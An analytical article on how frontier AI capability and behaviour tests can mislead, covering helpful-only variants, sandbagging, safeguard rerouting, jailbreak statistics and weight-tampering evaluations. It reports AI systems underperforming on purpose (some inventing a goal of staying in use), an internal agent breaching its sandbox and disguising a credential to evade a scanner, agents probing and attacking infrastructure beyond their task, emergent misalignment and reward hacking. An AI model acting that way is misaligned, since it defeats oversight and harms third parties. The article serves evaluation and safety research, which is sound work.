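- Both Qwen versions and helpful-only Sonnet 4 showed some *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. One Qwen version suggested crimes to users and wished for world domination. Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often, usually by wishing for fewer restrictions so that it could help more.
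- Most of the variants encouraged users who expressed delusions.
- Most went on helping with harmful requests even when a system prompt told them to refuse.
- One Qwen version and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret after complying, which suggests that they had learned to comply without acquiring a consistent character.

Only the developers know exactly how they trained these variants, so the researchers made their own. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, and added maths problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models had many of the same faults. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, they saw no severe misalignment, and the models seldom complied with harmful requests. The faults therefore probably came from the compliance training rather than from fine-tuning in general.

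The researchers then tried to give the models a more coherent character. They wrote a constitution describing how a good helpful-only model should behave and trained the models on questions about it. Some models also learned from synthetic documents based on the constitution. These models still complied with harmful requests, but they were less misaligned, expressed regret about their answers less often and more reliably followed instructions to refuse. They continued to encourage delusions, and some still described themselves as ordinary harmless assistants. The researchers looked for hidden triggers that would bring the misalignment back and found none that worked consistently, though they could not rule them out.

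If a helpful-only variant encourages a deluded user, that hardly affects a measurement of its capability, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the variant to infer how the released model behaves. Output from the variant asking for fewer restrictions may result from the training that removed its refusals, and is weak evidence about the model customers use.

### Deliberate underperformance

A variant that answers every question may still get some wrong on purpose. OpenAI's experiment with Astra showed that a model can lower its own score when told to, and that a monitor reading the model's reasoning may miss most of the deliberate mistakes.

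Removing refusals does not stop a model from deliberately underperforming on tests, and can make it do so more often. The MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems, a goal to pursue, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the setup as a test and rejected it. The helpful-only version underperformed much more often, and its reasoning explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. This result does not mean that published helpful-only scores for Opus 4.5 are too low, because most capability tests don't give the model a reason to fail. But testers can't assume that a more compliant model will respond to tests more honestly.

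The models trained on synthetic documents underperformed more than either the ordinary models or the other helpful-only models. They occasionally underperformed even when given no goal, after inventing one such as staying in use. The training improved their character in most respects but made them less reliable for measuring capability, at least when they thought a good result might lead to retraining.

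Developers can check test transcripts for signs of underperformance. The blogger Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of one such check. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6, covering two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only one. It had Sonnet 4.5 grade each for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and for signs that the model had considered any of these. This is an easy way to catch a tester's most obvious errors, such as mistaking refusals for inability. It is much less informative about a model that hides what it is doing, because the grader sees only the transcript.

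### Weak elicitation and task-specific training

Even a variant that complies fully and tries hard may do badly if the tester gives it poor tools or too little time. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 changed enormously with the harness, though the benchmark contains nothing likely to trigger a refusal. A helpful-only variant in a weak harness can therefore score below the ordinary model in a good one.

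More computation can also raise a model's measured capability. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on biology, the standard reasoning version was close to the company's "High" threshold. OpenAI therefore also tested gpt-5-thinking-pro, which works on a problem in parallel and can do better on some tests. A developer that tested only the standard version might have misjudged whether its most capable product reached the threshold.

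In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler argues that developers should go further than removing refusals and train versions specifically for the dangerous task. He says companies underestimate risk if they never find out how capable such training could make a model at something like designing a new bioweapon. A helpful-only variant will attempt that work, but developers may not have trained it to do the work well.

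OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, called for this kind of fine-tuning, followed by tests with and without mitigations. Adler praised OpenAI as the only company to have made this commitment, but found limited evidence that it had followed through. In April, Goldbach (2025) reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model and had never published how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score after fine-tuning. These criticisms concern OpenAI's practice in early 2025 and don't show what it did for Astra.

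Cost is one reason for not measuring capability with refusals and filters removed. People familiar with the tests told Goldbach's source that the tests require outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power.

A reader of Adler's post objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on release day, because people keep building better tools for it and fine-tuning it for new purposes. Adler agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

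Fine-tuning can also lead testers to underestimate or overestimate a model's capability. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) warns that fine-tuned models can give incoherent answers, which automated safety graders judge unreliably. A tester could mistake a model damaged by bad training for one that lacks a dangerous skill. Successful fine-tuning can cause the opposite error, because it may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had. The difference doesn't matter when assessing the risk from stolen weights, since a thief could do the same training. But the result is not reliable evidence of what a customer could do with the released model without fine-tuning.

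### What access to the weights adds

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much testers miss when they change only the prompts. They applied eight *unlearning* methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a model, to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model. With one model published by another team, this gave them 65 models with suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the input and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal activations.

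The original model answered 70% of the hazardous-biology questions correctly. One unlearning method reduced this to 24%, about the same as guessing. The best input attack raised the score to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%. A tester who could only write prompts would have wrongly concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

The other methods showed the same pattern. For the best model from each, the strongest input attack reached 27% to 39%, and the strongest tampering attack reached 36% to 71%. The model with the 36% result often struggled to write fluent text, so its resistance was unimpressive.

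The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning is therefore useful even for a model whose weights will never be public, because it gives a cautious estimate of what future prompts might extract. But the estimate can still be too low. When UK AISI used an attack it had kept from most of the team, fine-tuning matched or beat it on only 60 of the 65 models.

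Results for refusals were similar but less certain. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. With so few models, Che and colleagues found no clear evidence that success with tampering reliably predicted success with prompt attacks. All their models were also built from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

Tampering didn't reveal the upper limit of capability either. On the original Llama model, with nothing removed, the best input attack scored 75% and the best tampering attack 71%. Access to the weights gives testers more ways to draw out a capability, but they still need to try input attacks.

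### Which capability claims the tests support

If a helpful-only variant completes a task, the test shows that the model can do it with those tools and that amount of computation, but not that a customer could get the released system to do the same. If the variant fails, the test shows only that this team did not get it to succeed with these methods. The claim that the model cannot do the task is much stronger, and it needs evidence about how hard the team tried and how far short the model fell.

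The best result from testing a model is a lower bound on what the model can do. If a team tries ten setups and the best solves 40% of the tasks, an eleventh could raise that figure but not lower it. Privileged access lets the team try more setups, including helpful-only variants and fine-tuning, but no team can try every prompt, tool and training run.

Treating a score as a lower bound on capability assumes that the successes are real. A score can be too high if the test environment leaks answers, as one of OpenAI's protein-binding tests did. The best of many noisy results can also be too high, which is why entering 27 variants on a leaderboard gives a developer an advantage. A tester should rerun the winning setup on fresh tasks before calling its score a lower bound.

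Evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is more durable than evidence that it hasn't. *Path to Astra* says a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the threshold, and better elicitation would not overturn that conclusion. If OpenAI had concluded that Astra fell just short, a better harness the following month might have reversed that conclusion. Bowen and colleagues therefore recommend leaving a safety margin below any limit.

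A capability score doesn't measure harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that harm also depends on the user's skills, materials and equipment. In one experiment it describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage procedure. A high score for writing protocols therefore doesn't show that a novice could carry one out, although the trial's result may not hold for 2026 models.

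## What tests of the released system can show

Most people who want to test a frontier model can access only the production system. They have some advantages over official evaluators: there are far more of them, they have no deadline, and they test the system that customers use. Their main difficulty is interpreting failures, because a safeguard may have stopped the request before the model did its best.

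### Where a request can stop

Suppose a customer asks for an exploit. The developer may already have restricted the customer's account, in which case the request fails at once or is subject to stricter rules. Otherwise, an input classifier can block the request. If the request gets through, the model can refuse. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier can stop the response. Some systems have a weaker model answer flagged requests.

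| Where the request stops | What the customer may see | What a careless tester may record |
|---|---|---|
| Account restriction | An error, or more refusals than other customers get | A model that refuses a lot |
| Input classifier | A block notice and no answer | A failed task |
| The model's own refusal | A polite refusal, or an answer too vague to use | A refusal, or poor work |
| Output classifier | An answer that breaks off or disappears | An incomplete answer |
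| Rerouting | A normal answer from another model, perhaps with a notice | The wrong model's score |

Outsiders can usually recognise a block notice or a refusal written by the model. An answer that breaks off suggests an output classifier, but a network fault can look similar. Account restrictions are hard to spot without a second account for comparison. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to GPT-6 Astra users it considers higher risk, so it might flag a tester halfway through a long run of dangerous-looking requests. The second half of the run would then test a stricter system than the first. A simple way to check for this is to repeat some of the early requests at the end.

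Customers of Claude Fable 5 see different responses to a flagged request depending on the product. According to Anthropic, its apps send the request to the latest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and notify the user. The API blocks the request by default and returns a category for the reason. Developers can turn on automatic fallback to another model, and the response then records the switch.

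These records help only testers who collect them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code logged each switch to Opus 4.8 as a separate event, so a script that saved only the answers could have credited Fable 5 with that model's work. In every independent test the article covers, Fable 5 refused some prompts or the system rerouted them. Some evaluators withheld their private questions because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 prompts and outputs for 30 days.

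A developer can also weaken answers without telling the customer. In the first edition of the Fable 5 system card, dated 9 June 2026, Anthropic described safeguards that limited the model's effectiveness on requests about frontier AI development, and said they "will not be visible to the user". By 11 June it had replaced them with the ordinary fallback to an Opus model. Anyone who tested on launch day how well Fable 5 could build AI training systems may have recorded deliberately weakened answers as the model's best. Without Anthropic's disclosure, an outsider would have struggled to distinguish the weakened answers from a lack of ability.

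Safeguards can also stop a task long after it has begun. For cybersecurity, Fable 5 has a probe that reads the model's activations and passes suspicious traffic to a separate classifier. Anthropic ran the safeguards on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* states that a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5, but this doesn't fit a probe that reads Fable 5's activations. A partial score on such a test could combine early work by Fable 5 with later work by Opus 4.8.

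The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards separately, to find the weak component, and together, to see how the whole system behaves. Outsiders can normally test them only together.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, so comparing them comes close to an experiment on how safeguards affect scores. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity and biology safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. In its June summary, Anthropic published scores for both versions on just four benchmarks. Two involve fixing real software, one using a desktop computer, and one working at a command line.

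| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On the first three, a test of Fable 5 is effectively a test of Mythos 5. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. If a share *f* of trials switches models, the score is

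(1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*,

where *a* is the score on trials that don't switch and *b* is the score on those that do. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 whenever it was left alone, the whole 3.7-point gap came from the 20.9% of trials that switched. Fable 5 must then have scored about 18 points lower on those trials than Mythos 5 did on comparable ones (3.7 divided by 0.209).

That loss is surprisingly large, because Opus 4.8 scores only 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the full benchmark. Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 on a random fifth of the trials would have lowered the score by about one point. The classifiers may have been triggered mostly by tasks on which Opus 4.8 is unusually weak, or switching models partway through a trial may itself lower the score. Some of the gap may also be chance. Anthropic ran 445 trials of Mythos 5, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.5 points on that score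 alone.

Without fallback, Fable 5 could have scored at most 79.1% if the classifiers had fired on the same trials and the tester had counted each block as a failure. It would have looked weaker than Opus 4.8, although its underlying model beats Opus 4.8 on all four benchmarks. An independent Terminal-Bench score for Fable 5 is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports whether fallback was on and how often it happened.

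The successor pair shows a similar difference. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about twice what chance would typically produce. Anthropic gives no fallback rate for this test. For most other benchmarks, its summary table has one score for the pair, so readers have to look up which version produced it.

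The missing comparisons matter more than the published ones because they are mostly in areas where the safeguards have the most effect. In June, Anthropic gave results on BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, only for Mythos 5. It also left Fable 5 out of its cybersecurity results, saying that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 because the classifiers fire consistently. In a test of writing working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. A customer who tested Fable 5 on that task could therefore have seen about a tenth of the success rate of Mythos 5, its underlying model.

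Safeguards can also hide harmless skills. ProgramBench is a demanding test of long coding work in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score for it in June because its cyber classifiers block this kind of task.

The June table's comparison of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on a benchmark of legal work is misleading. Mythos 5 scored 16.9% on the benchmark's public questions and Fable 5 scored 13.3% on a private set, so the difference can't be counted as another effect of safeguards.

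Some safety scores also hardly differ. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.94% of harmful requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. Those requests covered 16 policy areas, while Fable 5's additional classifiers concentrate on a few. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of sensitive but acceptable requests. Anthropic ran that test with model switching active, so Opus 4.8 may have answered some of the rest, and its answers would presumably not count as refusals.

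Rerouting also complicates claims about behaviour. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because they are the same underlying model, but the system card describes Fable 5's overall behaviour as generally a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. When Anthropic tried to elicit misuse from Fable 5, over half of the transcripts included a switch to Opus 4.8. In a later audit of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that rerouting made several behaviour scores slightly worse because the replacement model was less aligned.

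A model's name does not fully specify its safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on cybersecurity with all safeguards off, but in the audit of fallback, "Mythos 5.1" meant the model with every classifier on except those for cybersecurity. Safeguards also change between releases. Fable 5.1 lets any customer look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still blocks the same work on compiled programs. Anthropic calls its June safety results for Fable 5 a snapshot, because it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from the model.

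### Restricted cyber access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue loosens Astra's limits on cybersecurity use for vetted users, much as Anthropic gives trusted partners access to Mythos 5. The two arrangements differ in two ways that matter to a tester.

OpenAI uses one name for both levels of access, so a score for "Astra" on exploit tasks could come from either. Anthropic uses two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so readers can at least tell that there are two configurations. But OpenAI published scores at both levels for a task its safeguards are meant to block, and Anthropic did not. Astra's two scores differ by about 90 points, which is direct evidence of how much a customer's test can miss.

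OpenAI's cyber safeguards block answers that break policy, whereas most of Anthropic's interfaces send flagged cyber requests to an older model. Blocking can reduce a test score to almost zero. With rerouting, the score is closer to the older model's, and a tester may not notice anything wrong.

Even with Daybreak Blue, customers can't measure the most important difference between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Yet with Daybreak Blue, Sol completed almost as many of the exploit tasks as Astra. Both models are close to the maximum, so these tasks can't distinguish a Critical model from one below that level. To check OpenAI's claim, a vetted customer would need much harder tests, involving unknown flaws in well-defended systems, and may not have permission to run them.

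### What a success or a failure establishes

A single verified success proves that the system can produce a result. Later failures by other people don't refute it, although they may show that the result is rare or that the developer has changed something.

To verify a success, the tester should check that the output works, that the model did the difficult part, and that the answer wasn't already in the prompt or easy to find online. In the contest Anthropic ran to find ways round its cyber safeguards, participants could use other tools and models, but the tested model had to do all the key intellectual work. The tester also needs to know which model answered. If the log records a switch to Opus 4.8, the success shows what the released system can do, but isn't evidence of what Fable 5 could do alone.

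A failure is much harder to interpret than a success because it may reflect incapacity, refusal, filtering or poor elicitation. Even if the model does lack the ability, users may easily overcome this. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that users can get round this by supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. A test that doesn't supply that knowledge therefore can't show that the model would fail if it were given it.

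Testers can narrow the causes by choosing tasks that the model can almost certainly do. Anthropic designed its cyber tests so that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them. It then had an automated attacker, built on a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, try to get each target model to do the tasks. The attacker could run for up to 400 turns, restart after a block and split a task into smaller parts. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Fable 5's underlying model is more capable than the older ones, so its lower rate must be due mainly to safeguards.

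Outsiders can use the same approach when an older model with weaker safeguards is still available. If the old model does a task and its successor fails, the successor probably doesn't fail for lack of ability. The comparison doesn't help with tasks the old model can't do, which matter most in deciding whether a new model is more dangerous.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of failing every time is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving

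(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives a *p* of about 0.99%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which here gives 1%. The tester can then be fairly confident that the success rate is no higher than about 1% for that kind of attempt on that system. The calculation gives no bound for a better prompt, a longer task, another harness or a version without the classifiers.

The upper bound is also valid only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the tester used 30 jailbreak templates ten times each, and a given template either always works or never does. The test then contains only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises to 9.5%. Even this higher bound applies only to templates like those in the sample.

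The results of testing Fable 5 depended heavily on the kind of attempt. An outside partner tried harmful single-turn cyber requests on the launch version of the safeguards, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of them. UK AISI tested the same version and within a few hours developed a jailbreak that got answers to single-turn cyber questions. The partner's test showed how the safeguards handled existing public jailbreaks, but not how they would handle new ones developed by skilled people.

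A very large number of attempts doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's public contest received about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and only two attacks worked on individual tasks. Anthropic estimates the total effort at around 1,000 hours, which is about 36 seconds per attempt. Trajectory Labs, one of the companies Anthropic asked to test the safeguards, spent five days adapting one strategy to the launch configuration and exploited a Firefox vulnerability using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The effort behind these attempts differs too much to treat them as draws from the same distribution.

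A smaller, private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.15%. But an attacker might be able to automate attacks through the API and rewind a conversation after a block, and Anthropic acknowledges that participants could do neither.

For rare successes, however, the number of attempts matters a great deal. If something works once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 300 has only a 26% chance of seeing it:

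1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

With 3,000 attempts, the chance is 95%:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Three thousand customers who each try once can easily find something that a small team of evaluators missed. A developer can automate thousands of short prompts before release, so the public's advantage is probably greatest where each attempt is long or uses an unusual combination of tools. Members of the public can also combine their results informally by publishing successes for others to check.

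Public reports of success seldom include a count of the failures, so they show that a result is possible but not how often it happens. A remarkable result reported by one user among thousands also needs more careful checking than usual, because when so many people are looking, a few will mistake a leaked answer or a faulty test for a real success.

### Harmless tasks that need the same skills

When safeguards block a dangerous task, an outsider can test the model on skills the task requires. Someone studying its ability to write exploits might ask it to debug a large program or explain how a known flaw arises. Safeguards should not block these requests, so a failure is better evidence of a real weakness. Bowen and colleagues similarly measured dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions that models seldom refused.

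Proxy tasks can badly underestimate a difference between models, though. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of them and Opus 4.8 78.1%. Yet Mythos 5 was ten times as likely to write a working Firefox exploit.

The newer models show the same pattern. In its OSS-Fuzz test, which is based on open-source software, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash on 78.7% of targets and Opus 5 on 79.4%. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Finding flaws and exploiting them are related skills, but doing well at one is a poor guide to doing well at the other. Fable 5.1's customers are allowed to look for flaws in source code, so the skill they can test is roughly the one on which the models differ least.

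An outsider can better judge whether a model could carry out a dangerous task by testing several of the skills it requires, then a harmless task that combines them. Good results still won't prove that the model can carry out the dangerous task from beginning to end. A poor result on one skill is useful evidence that it can't, if that skill is essential and the tester gave the model good tools and enough time.

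### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Anyone with enough computing power can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and measure the difference. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., July 2025) provides software for doing this. It removes safeguards either by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance or by refusal ablation, which suppresses the internal activations associated with refusing.

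The team at FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models, Meta's open-weight family, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, or weights. It measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and willingness with a separate set of open-ended dangerous requests. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gave what the researchers called "effective dangerous capability". They found that:

- larger models answered more of the biology questions correctly
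- the original models tended to refuse the dangerous requests, but complied at high rates once the team had removed their safeguards
- the difference in effective dangerous capability before and after removal grew with model size.

The researchers needed only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers to get the fine-tuning results. This is good evidence that refusals in these models were easy to remove and hid knowledge that grew with scale.

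The combined measure is a less convincing estimate of danger. A model that knows nothing and complies with everything would still score about 25% by guessing on the multiple-choice questions. Multiplying the two averages also assumes that the model is equally likely to comply on topics it understands well and topics it doesn't. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their datasets are small and may not fully reveal a model's dangerous capabilities, and that the toolkit includes only two ways of removing safeguards.

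The Llama 3 results are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 study by MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers is more useful because it examined more than whether the models complied. It found side effects in altered versions of Qwen, which are a good reason to use modified open-weight models as stand-ins for other models' capabilities but not for their behaviour.

Testers can use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed as a stand-in for a closed model. If the stand-in completes a dangerous task, and the closed model beats it on every related harmless task, the closed model can probably do the dangerous task too. This inference could still be wrong if the models' training data differ, for instance if the closed model's developer filtered out the relevant knowledge. Testers also can't use this method to detect dangerous capabilities beyond those of the best open-weight model,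 because a stronger closed model might succeed at a task the stand-in fails.

Developers also use stand-ins. Anthropic had most of its outside testers attack Opus 4.8 protected by safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The similarity makes the results relevant to Fable 5, but Anthropic notes that the two models' probes differ because each uses a particular model's activations. A bypass might therefore work on one model and fail on the other.

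### Bypasses that people find in public

Bypassing a released system's safeguards can reveal a capability that the safeguards normally hide. If a user gets past them and the output works, the system had that capability at the time. A successful bypass is often the only direct evidence of such a capability available to people without privileged access.

Bypasses go out of date quickly. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, experts at UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that elicited prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI later updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version. The finding is strong evidence about the system UK AISI attacked, but the security of the updated system remains uncertain. Fixing a bypass in the classifiers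 doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps the underlying capability.

A partial bypass of a model's safeguards can make the model look weaker than it is. After about two more days of testing Fable 5, UK AISI could sometimes get it to take several harmful steps in a row, but couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks. UK AISI had separately tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts. The safeguards therefore probably limited Fable 5 more than any lack of skill did. Anyone who saw only the jailbroken answers couldn't have known this.

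## Judging behaviour that changes with the version and its surroundings

If one version of a model can write an exploit, another version with the same weights probably can too, if nothing blocks it. Behaviour carries over much less reliably. GPT-6 Astra never touched the decoy in OpenAI's honeypot test, yet in UK AISI's simulations it attacked targets outside its task in more than a quarter of runs. A claim such as "Astra respects boundaries" is incomplete unless it specifies the version, task, tools and instructions.

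Propensity is a rate for a particular model in a particular setting. Six things can change it:

- Later training can add or remove a habit. Claude Opus 4 followed harmful system prompts much less often after Anthropic changed its training.
- The system prompt can tell the model what is out of bounds.
- The harness determines what the model can touch and whether anyone has to approve its actions.
- A long task gives the model more chances to do something unwanted, and it may lose track of its early instructions.
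- A large reasoning budget lets the model keep looking after the permitted routes have failed.
- Monitoring can interrupt the model, and a model that expects someone to check its work may act differently.

Moving a model from a research cluster to a customer usually changes several of these at once, so a difference in behaviour between two versions rarely has a single obvious cause.

### Failures in internal use of a long-running model

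In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased mathematical model that could work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited number of staff began using the model, it did things that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, OpenAI had the model compete on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to block outside access, then submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step.

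In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. It stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it did this to get past the scanner. A control that checked actions one at a time might have accepted each step.

OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and made those sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that reads a session as a whole and can pause it until the user has looked at it.

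Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity, but it published no counts. This is useful evidence that the monitor detects the kinds of failure that led OpenAI to build it, but weaker evidence that it would detect new kinds. Randomness and gaps in the reconstruction also meant that the model did not always attempt the same thing in the replays.

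Some of the misses sound worse than "low-severity" suggests. The model once issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on a machine, but the command timed out. It also explored other running machines without a good reason and tried, but failed, to enter some that belonged to other employees. If OpenAI graded these by their outcomes, the grades are weak evidence of what the model would do on a machine where the command worked.

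On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The same day, it found evidence linking its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, OpenAI had monitored models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and less in research workloads such as evaluations. A good record in one kind of internal use therefore did not show that models would behave well in another.

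### The Hugging Face incident as a comparison of versions

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI had switched off the production classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the system prompts and automatic action reviews that OpenAI uses in its products.

OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI does not say that this is the long-horizon model, so the two may be different. The other model involved was Sol, which customers could already use, but here it ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards.

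METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that the research model accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents and Sol for about 5%. These shares don't show how likely each model was to attack, because OpenAI might have launched many more copies of the research model.

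Participation rates, roughly calculated from METR's figures, give a fairer comparison. METR received transcripts from 1,074 research-model agents and 122 Sol agents that had interacted with the main message board, an improvised channel that supposedly isolated agents used to exchange information. About 700 agents joined the attack. If 5% of them were Sol, then about 30% of the Sol agents on the board took part, compared with about 60% of the research-model agents. This suggests that the research model was more inclined to join, but the two groups may have had different tasks and time budgets.

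The rate also depends heavily on which agents one counts, so one could defensibly say either that most agents attacked or that very few did. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board and about 700 attacked. Assuming at least 20,000 launches, fewer than 4% of all the agents took part, but 58% of those on the board did. Of the 533 that had already been active on the board for several hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

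Agents mostly reached the board because they were stuck. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. METR adds that the test's creators unintentionally included many flaws that cannot be exploited in the intended way.

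The mix of tasks can change an overall rate even when the model stays exactly the same. Suppose a model breaks out of bounds on 10% of impossible tasks and never on others. If a share *h* of its tasks are impossible, its overall rate is

0.10 × *h*.

With *h* at 22%, the rate is 2.2%. For a customer whose tasks are impossible only 1% of the time, it is 0.1%. These rates are invented, but they show why the result of a test full of broken tasks can't be converted directly into a rate for ordinary work.

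OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to probe their surroundings and join the board the longer they worked, and it had given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, which let them work for longer. The models rarely gave up on a task, which is a large part of what makes them useful.

OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but copied the original instead and was rewarded for it. Probing of infrastructure outside the task rose during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat in that model's training, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. An early checkpoint from such a run could therefore look much safer than the finished model.

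A shared family name is also a poor guide to behaviour. In a separate episode on 19 July, another internal model gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says the model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training. The episode is a reason to test Astra for similar behaviour, but it doesn't show that Astra behaves that way.

### What the attacking agents did and wrote

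METR had the raw chains of thought for about 1,300 agents, which leave little doubt that agents often knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, "not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the samples METR checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

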